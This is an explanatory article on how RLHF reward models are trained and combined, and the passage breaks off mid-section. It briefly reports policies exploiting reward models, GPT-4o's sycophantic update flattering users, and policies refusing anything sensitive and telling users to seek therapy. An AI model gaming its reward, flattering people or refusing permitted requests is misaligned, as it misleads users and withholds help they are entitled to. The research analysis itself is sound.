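# Combining Reward Models Trained on Different Annotators and Prompts

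## How reward models are trained and why developers combine them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people will like the response. Developers use these numbers to adjust a language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

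Large developers often have more than one reward model. One might be trained on paid annotators' judgments about everyday requests, another on safety specialists' judgments about dangerous ones, and a third on the feedback buttons that users press in the product. Training requires a single score per response, so developers have to decide how to combine the models' scores. Many of the problems with combining them come from how the scores are produced.

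### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt x and two responses and marks the better one. The preferred response is written y⁺ and the other y⁻. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The label is relative, so y⁺ may still be a poor response. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that when several people judge the same responses, their judgments are aggregated before training starts. A first round of combining can therefore happen before any reward model exists.

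The reward model usually starts life as a language model, to which developers add a final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

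P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where E is the average over the dataset. If the reward model puts the winner two points ahead, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If it puts the winner two points behind, the comparison adds 2.13.

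When this works, the reward model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities its scores imply match the rates at which people choose. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out helpfulness comparisons. This result does not establish that they are calibrated on other kinds of comparisons.

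People's choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if a majority prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that training then returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training therefore produces scores even when no set of scores explains the choices. Even a perfect fit can lose information. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the two responses get equal scores, just as they would if every annotator had no preference.

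The loss contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, and this leaves something undetermined. Take any function C(x) of the prompt and add it to all the scores for that prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Then

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)]

= r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

and the loss does not move. C(x) is the prompt offset. The comparisons do nothing to pin it down, so a score of 4 for an answer about tax and a score of 2 for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better. With one reward model this is mostly a curiosity. With several it starts to matter, because, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out, any non-linear transformation of the score is sensitive to the offset. A weighted sum of two reward models is safe within a prompt, since the two offsets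 add up to one more function of the prompt. Taking the lower of the two scores is not.

### From scores to a trained policy

The easiest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n responses, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly used n = 16 when they collected data this way. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model itself. It can make a response at most n times as likely as it was, because a response must be among the n samples to be chosen.

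Reinforcement learning changes the language model, called the policy, and has no such ceiling. Developers therefore build in a brake. They keep a copy of the starting model, the reference policy π₀, and subtract a KL penalty that grows as the policy π moves away from it. Training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

where β sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

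π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution can be checked by writing the objective for each prompt in terms of π*, which gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

The ideal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by two points. With β = 1, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other; with β = 0.5, about 55 times as often. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. The size of score differences therefore matters in training, but a test that only checks whether a reward model ranks pairs correctly does not measure it. The prompt offset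 does not affect the ideal policy because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma.

A reward model's score is a prediction of how people would judge a response, and a policy optimised hard against it learns to exploit the places where the prediction is wrong. The score then keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does become better at earning the score, but the score was the wrong target.

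Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled the data used to train a second, proxy reward model. Optimising too much against the proxy lowered the gold model's score. The relationship between the amount of optimisation and the gold score differed in mathematical form between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, but in both cases its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model.

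Bai and colleagues ran a version with human data, splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used as the reward gave higher scores. This test can only understate the problem, because the same kinds of people judged the same kinds of prompts in both halves, so a mistake common to both models would not show.

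Developers encounter reward model exploitation in production. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a policy partly on a prediction of which responses users would mark with a heart. When optimized too heavily for this prediction, the policy began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

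### Why one developer has several reward models

Two preference datasets can differ in the people who judged, the instructions they followed, the prompts, and the models that wrote the responses.

People often disagree about which response is better. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers they hired agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The judge can also be a model. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness data, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict. Instructions matter as much as the judge. Bai and colleagues asked for the more helpful response in one dataset and the more harmful one in the other, so a reward model learns different things from each. The people and their instructions together make up the annotator pool.

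The prompt distribution, meaning which prompts appear and how often, can be unintentionally skewed. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions, which users left on roughly 0.1% of messages, clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

Reward models also differ in who or what wrote the responses they were trained on, which is the easiest difference to overlook. Each family of language models has its own phrasing, so Lambert advises collecting comparisons on responses from the model being trained or a close relative. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models only on text from language models. One of the worst failures involved a pair of human-written answers about American presidential elections, where the reward models scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

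In practice, these differences occur together. Han and colleagues used three reward models: one trained on users' heart reactions in ordinary conversations, one on annotators' comparisons for general and reasoning tasks, and one on experts' judgments of safety violations for adversarial prompts. If two of these models disagree about a response, developers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the disagreement comes from the people, the instructions or the prompts.

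One reason developers don't collect a single dataset that covers everything is that different tasks need different data. Ordinary users seldom write the adversarial prompts that a safety model has to train on, and Meta used separate helpfulness and safety reward models for *Llama 2* (2023). Collecting preference data is also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, and many teams use an existing reward model instead of collecting data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses one team's reward model to score responses to prompts from another team's dataset.

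Separate models also let the developer adjust how much each goal counts. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on heart reactions. In a live test, the largest weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 28% over the baseline, while the helpfulness and safety scores fell.

Changing the mix of reward signals can make a model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

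Some developers have since moved away from reward models of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces them with a language model that judges responses against written rubrics, and merges more than ten specialist policies into one by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences from the specialists. This method still requires weights. If each specialist were the exact solution above for its own reward, with the same π₀ and β, and the weights summed to one, the merged policy would be proportional to π₀ times the exponential of the weighted sum of the rewards divided by β. A developer would get the same policy by optimising the weighted sum of the scores directly.

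### One medical question and two reward models

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. The developer has a helpfulness model, trained on crowdworkers' judgments about recipes, essays and code, and a safety model, trained on specialists' judgments about requests for poisons and weapons. Neither has met a question like this one. It is off-distribution for both. There are three candidate responses:

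| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Helpfulness plus half of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, with warning signs | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Dose ten times too high, confidently put | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Refusal, with advice to see a doctor | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |

In the example of the two doses, the helpfulness model scores the overdose higher because its annotators tended to prefer confident prose and its training data didn't teach paediatric dosing. The safety model gives both answers the same score because it responds to any quantity of any drug. Neither model scores the correct answer higher, so no choice of positive weights can rank it first. *Rufus-Air* reports a milder real example, in which the developers left out instruction-following prompts because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. That limit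 might come from unfamiliar prompts or from the difficulty of the task.

The correct dose and the refusal raise another problem, because the two groups of annotators may want different things, and more data would not make them agree. The refusal's total of 3.0 doesn't show that one model ranked it last. Real reward models split in the same way. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on harmlessness data alone and tested them on XSTest, which includes prompts that only sound dangerous. The models scored the correct response higher 98.7% of the time when it was a refusal, but only 5.8% of the time when it was an answer.

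The scale of each model's scores also affects which response wins. The safety scores span 4.5 points and the helpfulness scores span 3. Halving the safety scores does not change the safety model's ranking, but it changes the winner from the refusal to the overdose. If the reference policy gave all three responses equal chances and β were 1, the ideal policy would go from refusing 74% of the time to recommending the overdose 48% of the time. Prompt offsets can also change the winner under other rules. For example, taking the lower of the two scores selects the refusal, but adding 10 to every safety score for this prompt, which does not affect the training loss, makes the same rule select the overdose.

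### Four views, and what divides them

One view is that developers should pool all the preference data and train a single reward model, which can learn to infer from the prompt which standard applies. Another is that they should train separate reward models and combine the scores with an explicit rule, so that they can see and adjust the trade-off. A third is that the reward models are uncertain evidence about one underlying reward, so developers should be cautious about a response when the models disagree on it. A fourth is that different groups of annotators want different things, and developers should represent each group instead of averaging their preferences together.

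*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* sorts annotators' judgments into extension, evidence and authority, and the last two are relevant to this dispute. Averaging the specialists' and crowdworkers' judgments is sensible if both groups are offering evidence about the right reply to the parent. But if each group has some authority over what the reply should be, an average may be a reply that neither would accept.

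Many of the remaining questions are empirical. Pooling reward models, or using one off the shelf, looks attractive if the models stay accurate on prompts and responses unlike their training data. If their accuracy collapses there, the combining rule hardly matters. Developers also need to know why reward models disagree, because the remedy is to represent the different groups if the cause is the annotators, and to collect better data if it is the prompts. Any rule that adds scores needs a point on one model to be worth about as much as a point on another. Where it isn't, developers have to choose how to normalise the rewards during training, which can change which behaviour is rewarded most. Finally, to discount the safety model on the question about the toddler's fever, a developer needs a way to detect that the question is unlike the model's training data, and the model returns only a score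 that looks like any other.

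## Pooling all the preference data into one reward model

A developer can avoid combining reward models by pooling the data, which means merging the comparisons from every annotator pool into one dataset and training a single reward model on it with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each response then gets one score, so the developer doesn't have to choose a combination rule.

The best argument for pooling is that datasets about different prompts need not conflict. If crowdworkers judged responses to requests for recipes and code while specialists judged responses to requests for poisons, a flexible enough model can match each group's judgments on its own prompts, because the prompt shows which standard applies. Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed reward models may have learned something like this, first classifying the request and then scoring the response accordingly. A weighted sum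 of two reward models is cruder because it adds the safety model's score even when the prompt asks for a recipe.

Pooling also puts every comparison on the same scale. A two-point lead means an 88% preference regardless of which annotator pool the comparison came from, at least where the model is calibrated. What the model learns from one dataset can also help it predict preferences in another. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built comparisons from votes on public forums by pairing answers to the same question that had different vote totals. It trained one 7-billion-parameter model on data from all of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and another on only the mathematics board. The mathematics model predicted the choices of ordinary chatbot users 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the other model. Much of what makes a mathematics answer good apparently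 applies to answers on other subjects too.

Small datasets gain most from this sharing. The same team trained models on 15 million StackExchange comparisons and then fine-tuned them on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. This first step improved results by more than 5% on many subtasks, and by more than 10% on some when the human data was scarce. *Omni-Reward* (2025) similarly reports that a reward model trained on a mixture of text, image and video tasks generalised better than models trained on one kind.

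Pooled models also do well on public tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight reward models trained on a mixture drawn from 40 million comparisons, 26 million of them curated. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) merges 40,476 samples from four groups of annotators made up of generalists, people with science degrees, working programmers and fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English. Reward models trained on the merged data beat the previous best by about ten percentage points on two benchmarks.

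These rankings show that a pooled model can be very good, but they don't compare it with separate models trained on the same data and combined well. Curation also matters, because it removed much of the disagreement that makes pooling difficult. Before training, the NVIDIA team collected three to five judgments per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the sample if even those were far apart.

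### Pooled data still carries weights

Pooling removes the combination rule but not the weights. If K datasets hold n₁, …, n_K comparisons, N in total, and Lᵢ is the average loss on dataset i, the pooled loss is

L_pool = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · Lᵢ

Pooling weights each dataset in proportion to its size. This may do little harm where only one dataset covers a kind of prompt, but where two cover the same prompts and disagree, their relative sizes decide which response the reward model prefers. Suppose one annotator pool prefers response A to response B 90% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. If the first pool supplies three quarters of the comparisons, the pooled preference for A is 72.5%, and the loss is lowest when A scores 0.97 points higher than B. If it supplies one quarter, the pooled preference for A falls to 37.5%, and the loss is lowest when B scores 0.51 points higher than A,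 even though neither pool's preferences have changed.

Harder comparisons also have more effect on the reward model. When the model gives probability p to the choice a person made, that comparison's effect on the model's parameters is proportional to 1 − p. A comparison that the model gets right by two points has a weight of 0.12, and one that it gets wrong by two points has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore warn that a pooled reward model drifts towards datasets with harder examples as well as larger ones.

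*AutoMixAlign* (2025) raises the opposite worry for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Giving every task equal weight in this setting may lead the model to concentrate on the easy tasks. Both effects are possible, so making the datasets equal in size does not give them equal influence. Individual hard examples produce larger gradients, but if their labels contradict each other, those gradients cancel and the consistent, easy examples have more influence.

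### Helpfulness and harmlessness at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues (2022) provide an early example of pooling and document its difficulties. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counted as the better one.

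The first round of collection gave 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A later round added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and a final round added 22,000 more, all for helpfulness. Simple pooling would therefore have raised the weight on helpfulness from 51% to 69% and then to 73%, only because of which data the team collected next.

The labels were rough. Anthropic let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and vetted their writing but not their choices. The workers agreed with the researchers' choices 63% of the time. The largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often, which is consistent with pooling averaging out individual mistakes.

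To see how much the two goals conflict, the team fixed the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, because harmlessness data trains a model to reward refusals and helpfulness data trains it to reward compliance. Models trained on a mixture could do well on both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions.

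Changing the weights directly gave the same result. When the team raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Adding a dataset about the quality of summaries did not reduce large models' accuracy on either the summaries or the original data. So the trouble came from combining helpfulness with harmlessness, not from pooling itself.

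The mixed reward model was also slightly under-confident, meaning people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores implied. The team found a more serious problem when training policies earlier in the project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

Bai and colleagues traced this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A policy can easily learn to earn a very good harmlessness score by declining to answer, but it needs skill to earn a good helpfulness score. On harmlessness prompts, the policy's scores had risen into the upper tail of the scores in the training data, where the reward model had seen few examples. On helpfulness prompts, they were still in the ordinary range. The policy was overoptimised for harmlessness and undertrained for helpfulness,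 even though a single reward model supplied both scores.

The instructions made this worse because workers picked the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from there. As a result, the data mostly taught the model what to avoid and contained few examples of a really good response to a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and talking the person out of it.

The team partly fixed this by including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This would not change an ideal policy, because the KL-penalised objective has a separate solution for each prompt. But a real policy shares its parameters across prompts and trains for a limited time, so the prompt mix determines which behaviour improves most. The developers therefore still had to choose a weighting, between two sets of prompts instead of two scores. For later projects, they recommended asking workers to choose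 the best response in both tasks.

### Choosing the weights by gradient

If pooling sets weights anyway, a developer may as well set them on purpose. Zeng and colleagues propose a method called MORE, for multi-objective reward learning. They think of each reward model's score as a shared reward, which reflects what all the datasets have in common, plus a drift specific to the data it was trained on. Ordinary training enlarges both. MORE tries to hold back the drift by choosing new weights for every batch:

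1. Draw a batch with comparisons from every dataset and run it through the model.
2. For each dataset i, compute gᵢ, the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's final layer. Using only this layer keeps the cost low.
3. Find the weights λᵢ, none negative and summing to one, that make the combined gradient Σ λᵢgᵢ as short as possible. A standard procedure, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, does this.
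4. Update the whole model on the loss Σ λᵢLᵢ.

A small example shows why a short gradient might help. Suppose two datasets have gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1), which have opposite signs in the first coordinate and match in the second. Equal weights give (1, 1), which follows the first dataset's sign in the first coordinate because its gradient is longer. MORE weights the first dataset by 0.25 and the second by 0.75, which cancels the first coordinate and gives (0, 1). A small enough step against this gradient in the final layer lowers both datasets' losses on the batch.

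Step 3 doesn't fully match the method's motivation. It shortens the whole gradient, not just the part that comes from drift, because nothing in the data separates drift from the shared reward. A dataset can get a high weight because the others contradict it or because its own gradient is small.

Zeng and colleagues tested MORE on five datasets, including the two from Anthropic. They drew about 40,000 training examples from each, so differences in dataset size had little effect on the results. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The smaller model in the table is Pythia-1.4B and the larger is Llama 2 7B.

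| Method | Accuracy, 1.4B | Calibration error, 1.4B | Accuracy, 7B | Calibration error, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models, each tested on its own dataset | 65.5% | 0.036 | 69.3% | 0.033 |
| Average of the five models' scores | 54.9% | 0.054 | 58.2% | 0.039 |
| Plain pooling | 62.4% | 0.054 | 70.1% | 0.057 |
| MORE | 63.3% | 0.036 | 70.3% | 0.046 |

The result in the second row favors pooling the most. Averaging the scores of five separate models was about 12 points less accurate than using one pooled model of the larger size, in part because models trained on one dataset often failed on the others. However, this was a simple average that didn't put the scores on one scale or ignore models outside their field.

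MORE hardly changes accuracy. It mainly affects calibration, which the authors argue matters for the policy. They had a language model, Alpaca-7B, write four responses to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one, and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies. With the larger reward models, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with MORE 45% of the time and the one trained with plain pooling 32% of the time. This experiment does not show that better calibration caused the gain, because picking the best of four responses uses only the order of the scores, and better calibration cannot help unless that order changes too.

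### Learning the weights from a target set

MORE aims to learn the preferences that the datasets share. A developer who knows which judgments to trust can train the reward model to match those instead. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own weight and learns the weights from a small, trusted target set.

Each comparison starts with a weight of one. The reward model first trains for part of a run, typically 5–10%. The method then computes how the loss on the target set would have changed if each comparison had counted slightly more or less. This quantity is called a metagradient, and computing it requires differentiating through the training steps. The method lowers the weights of comparisons that hurt performance on the target set, raises the weights of those that help, and continues training. After a full run,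 the reward model restarts training from the beginning, keeping the comparison weights learned so far.

The main training data was 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a site where the public votes on chatbot responses. For one target, the team used science, mathematics and coding comparisons, some of them from the specialists in the NVIDIA dataset. Ordinary training on the Arena votes gave a loss of 0.6631 on the target's held-out comparisons. A model that always answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little from the public's votes about what specialists prefer. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.5572, which shows that the Arena data contained useful comparisons but the rest had outweighed them in ordinary training.

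The method uses trusted data that ordinary training does not, which could make the comparison unfair. The team therefore gave both approaches the same number of trusted comparisons. At every number they tried, setting aside 250 as the target and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them.

Learned weights also made machine-labeled data useful. Gemini 3 Flash relabeled the Arena comparisons and matched the human choice 68% of the time. When all labels counted equally, adding 110,000 of these machine labels to 45,000 human ones gave no improvement over the human labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source. The weights also undid the damage in most of the tests that added 10,000 comparisons flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs.

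Most of these experiments used a reward model with only half a billion parameters, but the weights learned on it also improved models of up to 7 billion. Overfitting is a risk. With a target of 3,000 expert-level comparisons, the first few adjustments improved results on held-out data, but later ones sometimes made them worse.

The target set matters most to the dispute over pooling because someone has to decide whose judgments go into it. That is easy in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. But for the parent's question about a feverish toddler, a target set from the safety specialists could produce different weights than one from the crowdworkers, and the method offers no way to choose between them.

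### Adding attribute ratings to the same model

Some datasets contain ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, instead of choices between two responses. Pooling can include these as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one language model with two output layers, or heads. The preference head gives a single score and learns from comparisons. The attribute head gives one number per attribute and learns from ratings. Training minimises the sum

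−E[log σ(w·(f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻)))] + E‖W f(x, y) − a‖²

where f(x, y) is the list of features that the shared model computes, w and W are the weights of the two heads, and a is the list of ratings. The two averages run over different datasets, which need not have any prompts in common. The heads influence each other only through f.

Joint training improved both heads. With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, the preference head's average on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, rose from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the attribute head's average rose from 66.0 to 79.9. Ordinary comparisons can therefore make up for a shortage of attribute ratings, which is useful because those ratings are expensive.

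Zhang and colleagues also compared joint training with training the two models separately and averaging their scores, which is close to the choice between pooling and composing. They took prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data and measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model. The separate pair did fairly well under reinforcement learning. Under best-of-n, it did worse than the plain preference model alone because the weak attribute model made the averaged score worse. The jointly trained model beat both the separate pair and the plain preference model in each test, and its preference head alone did about as well as the average of its two heads.

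A theorem in the paper is meant to explain this last result. It shows that the average attribute score is at least c·r − ε, where r is the preference score and c and ε are constants, so a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The proof assumes that attribute ratings and preferences are, on the whole, positively correlated. That is reasonable for correctness and helpfulness, but it may fail for conflicting goals, like the two at Anthropic, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

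### Carrying data from round to round

Developers who repeat RLHF face the same choice after each round. The updated policy writes different responses, people judge them, and the developer has one more dataset and one more reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of carrying these datasets and reward models forward over four rounds. In each round the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for the human judges. The reward models being trained had only 70 or 160 million parameters.

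Training a new reward model on all the accumulated comparisons worked best. Training on only the latest data, or on a sample that kept the total amount of data constant, gave lower gold scores. The team also tried keeping the old reward models and merging them by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the smaller reward models, averaging scores or parameters did no better overall than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling by the fourth round. Some overoptimisation remained with every method, and gains shrank after the third round.

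This is good evidence for pooling when the responses change but the judge stays the same. Part of the advantage comes from having more data per model, since the constant-size sample lost much of that advantage. Training the reward model also takes more compute with every round. Because one gold model supplied every label, the experiment contained no disagreement between annotators.

### Conflict hidden inside one score

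Pooling is most open to criticism for hiding disagreement between annotators behind a single score. With separate models, a developer could see the scores diverge. When the data doesn't identify the annotators, pooled training can amount to using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives, even though nobody decided to adopt it.

Defenders of pooling reply that larger models handle conflicting preferences better. The Anthropic results support this, and results from Zeng and colleagues support it in part. Their pooled model trailed the five separate models by about three points of accuracy at 1.4 billion parameters and was slightly ahead at 7 billion, although the larger model also came from a newer family. At 7 billion, the pooled model still trailed on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the two datasets most clearly in conflict,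 and its overall lead came from the other datasets.

Larger pooled models ranked responses more accurately, but their calibration did not improve. Their calibration error was 0.054 at 1.4 billion parameters, 0.057 at 7 billion and 0.056 at 13 billion, while the separate models' error fell from 0.036 to 0.028. The larger pooled models were therefore no better at estimating how much better one response is than another, and reinforcement learning depends on those differences.

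Wang, Lin and colleagues found a similar limit across models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, and on questions with correct answers, the larger ones improved on more of the tests. Test sets of subjective preferences showed no such trend. The researchers attribute this partly to style, because length and formatting had less influence on their larger models but still swayed some of the human and AI judges.

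Making the reward model larger can only help with conflicts that it can resolve from its input. A large model can learn to apply different standards to a request for a recipe and a request for a poison, because the prompts differ. But if two groups of people disagree about the same response to the same prompt, the input is identical, so a model of any size has to give the response the same score for both groups.

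## Keeping reward models separate and combining their scores by a rule

The main argument for keeping reward models separate is that a developer can see where they disagree before combining their scores. The combining rule is a short, explicit formula, so a developer whose policy refuses too often can change one number in it, or replace the safety model, without retraining the helpfulness model. Changing the implicit weights in a pooled model requires retraining it.

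The developer then has to choose a rule for combining the scores. The rules in use differ mainly in how much a high score from one model can make up for a low score from another.

### The weighted sum and the policy it produces

The simplest rule adds the scores, with a fixed weight for each component reward model:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(x, y)

The effect on the policy follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem. Let πᵢ be the ideal policy for component i alone, with the same reference policy π₀ and the same β for every component. Rearranging its formula gives

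exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β) = Zᵢ(x) · πᵢ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

The ideal policy for the weighted sum is proportional to π₀ · exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ/β), which is π₀ times the product of these exponentials, each raised to the power wᵢ. Substituting, and dropping the Zᵢ because they are constant for a given prompt, gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 − Σᵢwᵢ) · Πᵢ πᵢ(y|x)^wᵢ

If the weights sum to one, the reference policy drops out, and the result is a weighted geometric mean of the policies each reward would have produced alone, with probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* while designing auctions in which advertisers bid to influence a generated text. If the weights sum to less than one, the reference policy gets the remaining weight. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the single-reward case to imitate a stronger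 or weaker KL penalty without retraining.

A geometric mean keeps a response rare if any one policy almost never produces it. Suppose the helpfulness policy gives response A a probability of 40% and the safety policy gives it 0.1%, while both give response B 10%. With equal weights, the geometric mean makes B five times as likely as A, whereas a plain average would make A about twice as likely as B. A very low safety score can therefore make a response rare under the weighted sum, but a high enough helpfulness score can always offset it.

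Dütting and colleagues show that fine-tuning on pooled example texts would give the plain average. They tried the plain average and the geometric mixture on advertisements for a fictitious airline and a fictitious resort. Texts from the plain average mentioned both brands at every airline weight they tried between 0.75 and 0.4. Texts from the geometric mixture mentioned both only at 0.5 and 0.45, and outside that range they advertised just one brand. The paper shows only one text per setting, but the results suggest that a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

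The result also lets developers change the weights after training. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) train one policy per reward and combine the policies' next-token probabilities at each step, choosing the token with the largest product Πᵢ πᵢ^wᵢ. This only approximates the ideal policy, because policies that assign similar probabilities to the next word can still favour different text after it. With three policies trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the policies' parameters. It did worse than retraining on the weighted sum when the goals were harmlessness and humour. It also requires running every policy at once.

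Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that developers shouldn't merge the rewards at all, because merging makes conflicting goals compete within each training update. Their method trains one policy per reward inside a shared model, plus a "negative" policy for responses that fail on any goal, and combines the policies at each token. On prompts from the Alpaca dataset, its average score for usefulness and harmlessness was 3.41, against 3.26 for summing the rewards and 3.25 for multiplying them. On two other datasets, it scored 0.12 and 0.04 higher than summing. Without the negative policy, the method's ideal result is the same geometric mixture that a weighted sum would give, so any gain that doesn't come from the negative policy has to come from easier optimisation.

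A developer who doesn't want to pick a weight can set a limit instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the best-known version, Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness (r) and another to score harm (c), then maximises average r while keeping average c at or below τ. The standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise r − λc, which is a weighted sum for any fixed λ, and adjust λ until the limit holds. Because the limit applies to the average, it can still hold when a few responses are very harmful, if the others are harmless enough.

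### Meta's two reward models and the switch between them

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when it built the chat models in *Llama 2*. It reasoned that a single model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better response, and that using two would make each model's task easier. Annotators followed separate guidelines for the two goals, and for safety they focused on writing adversarial prompts.

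The two models still shared data. Meta trained the helpfulness model on its helpfulness comparisons mixed with safety and public data, and the safety model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Meta then tested each model on both kinds of comparison:

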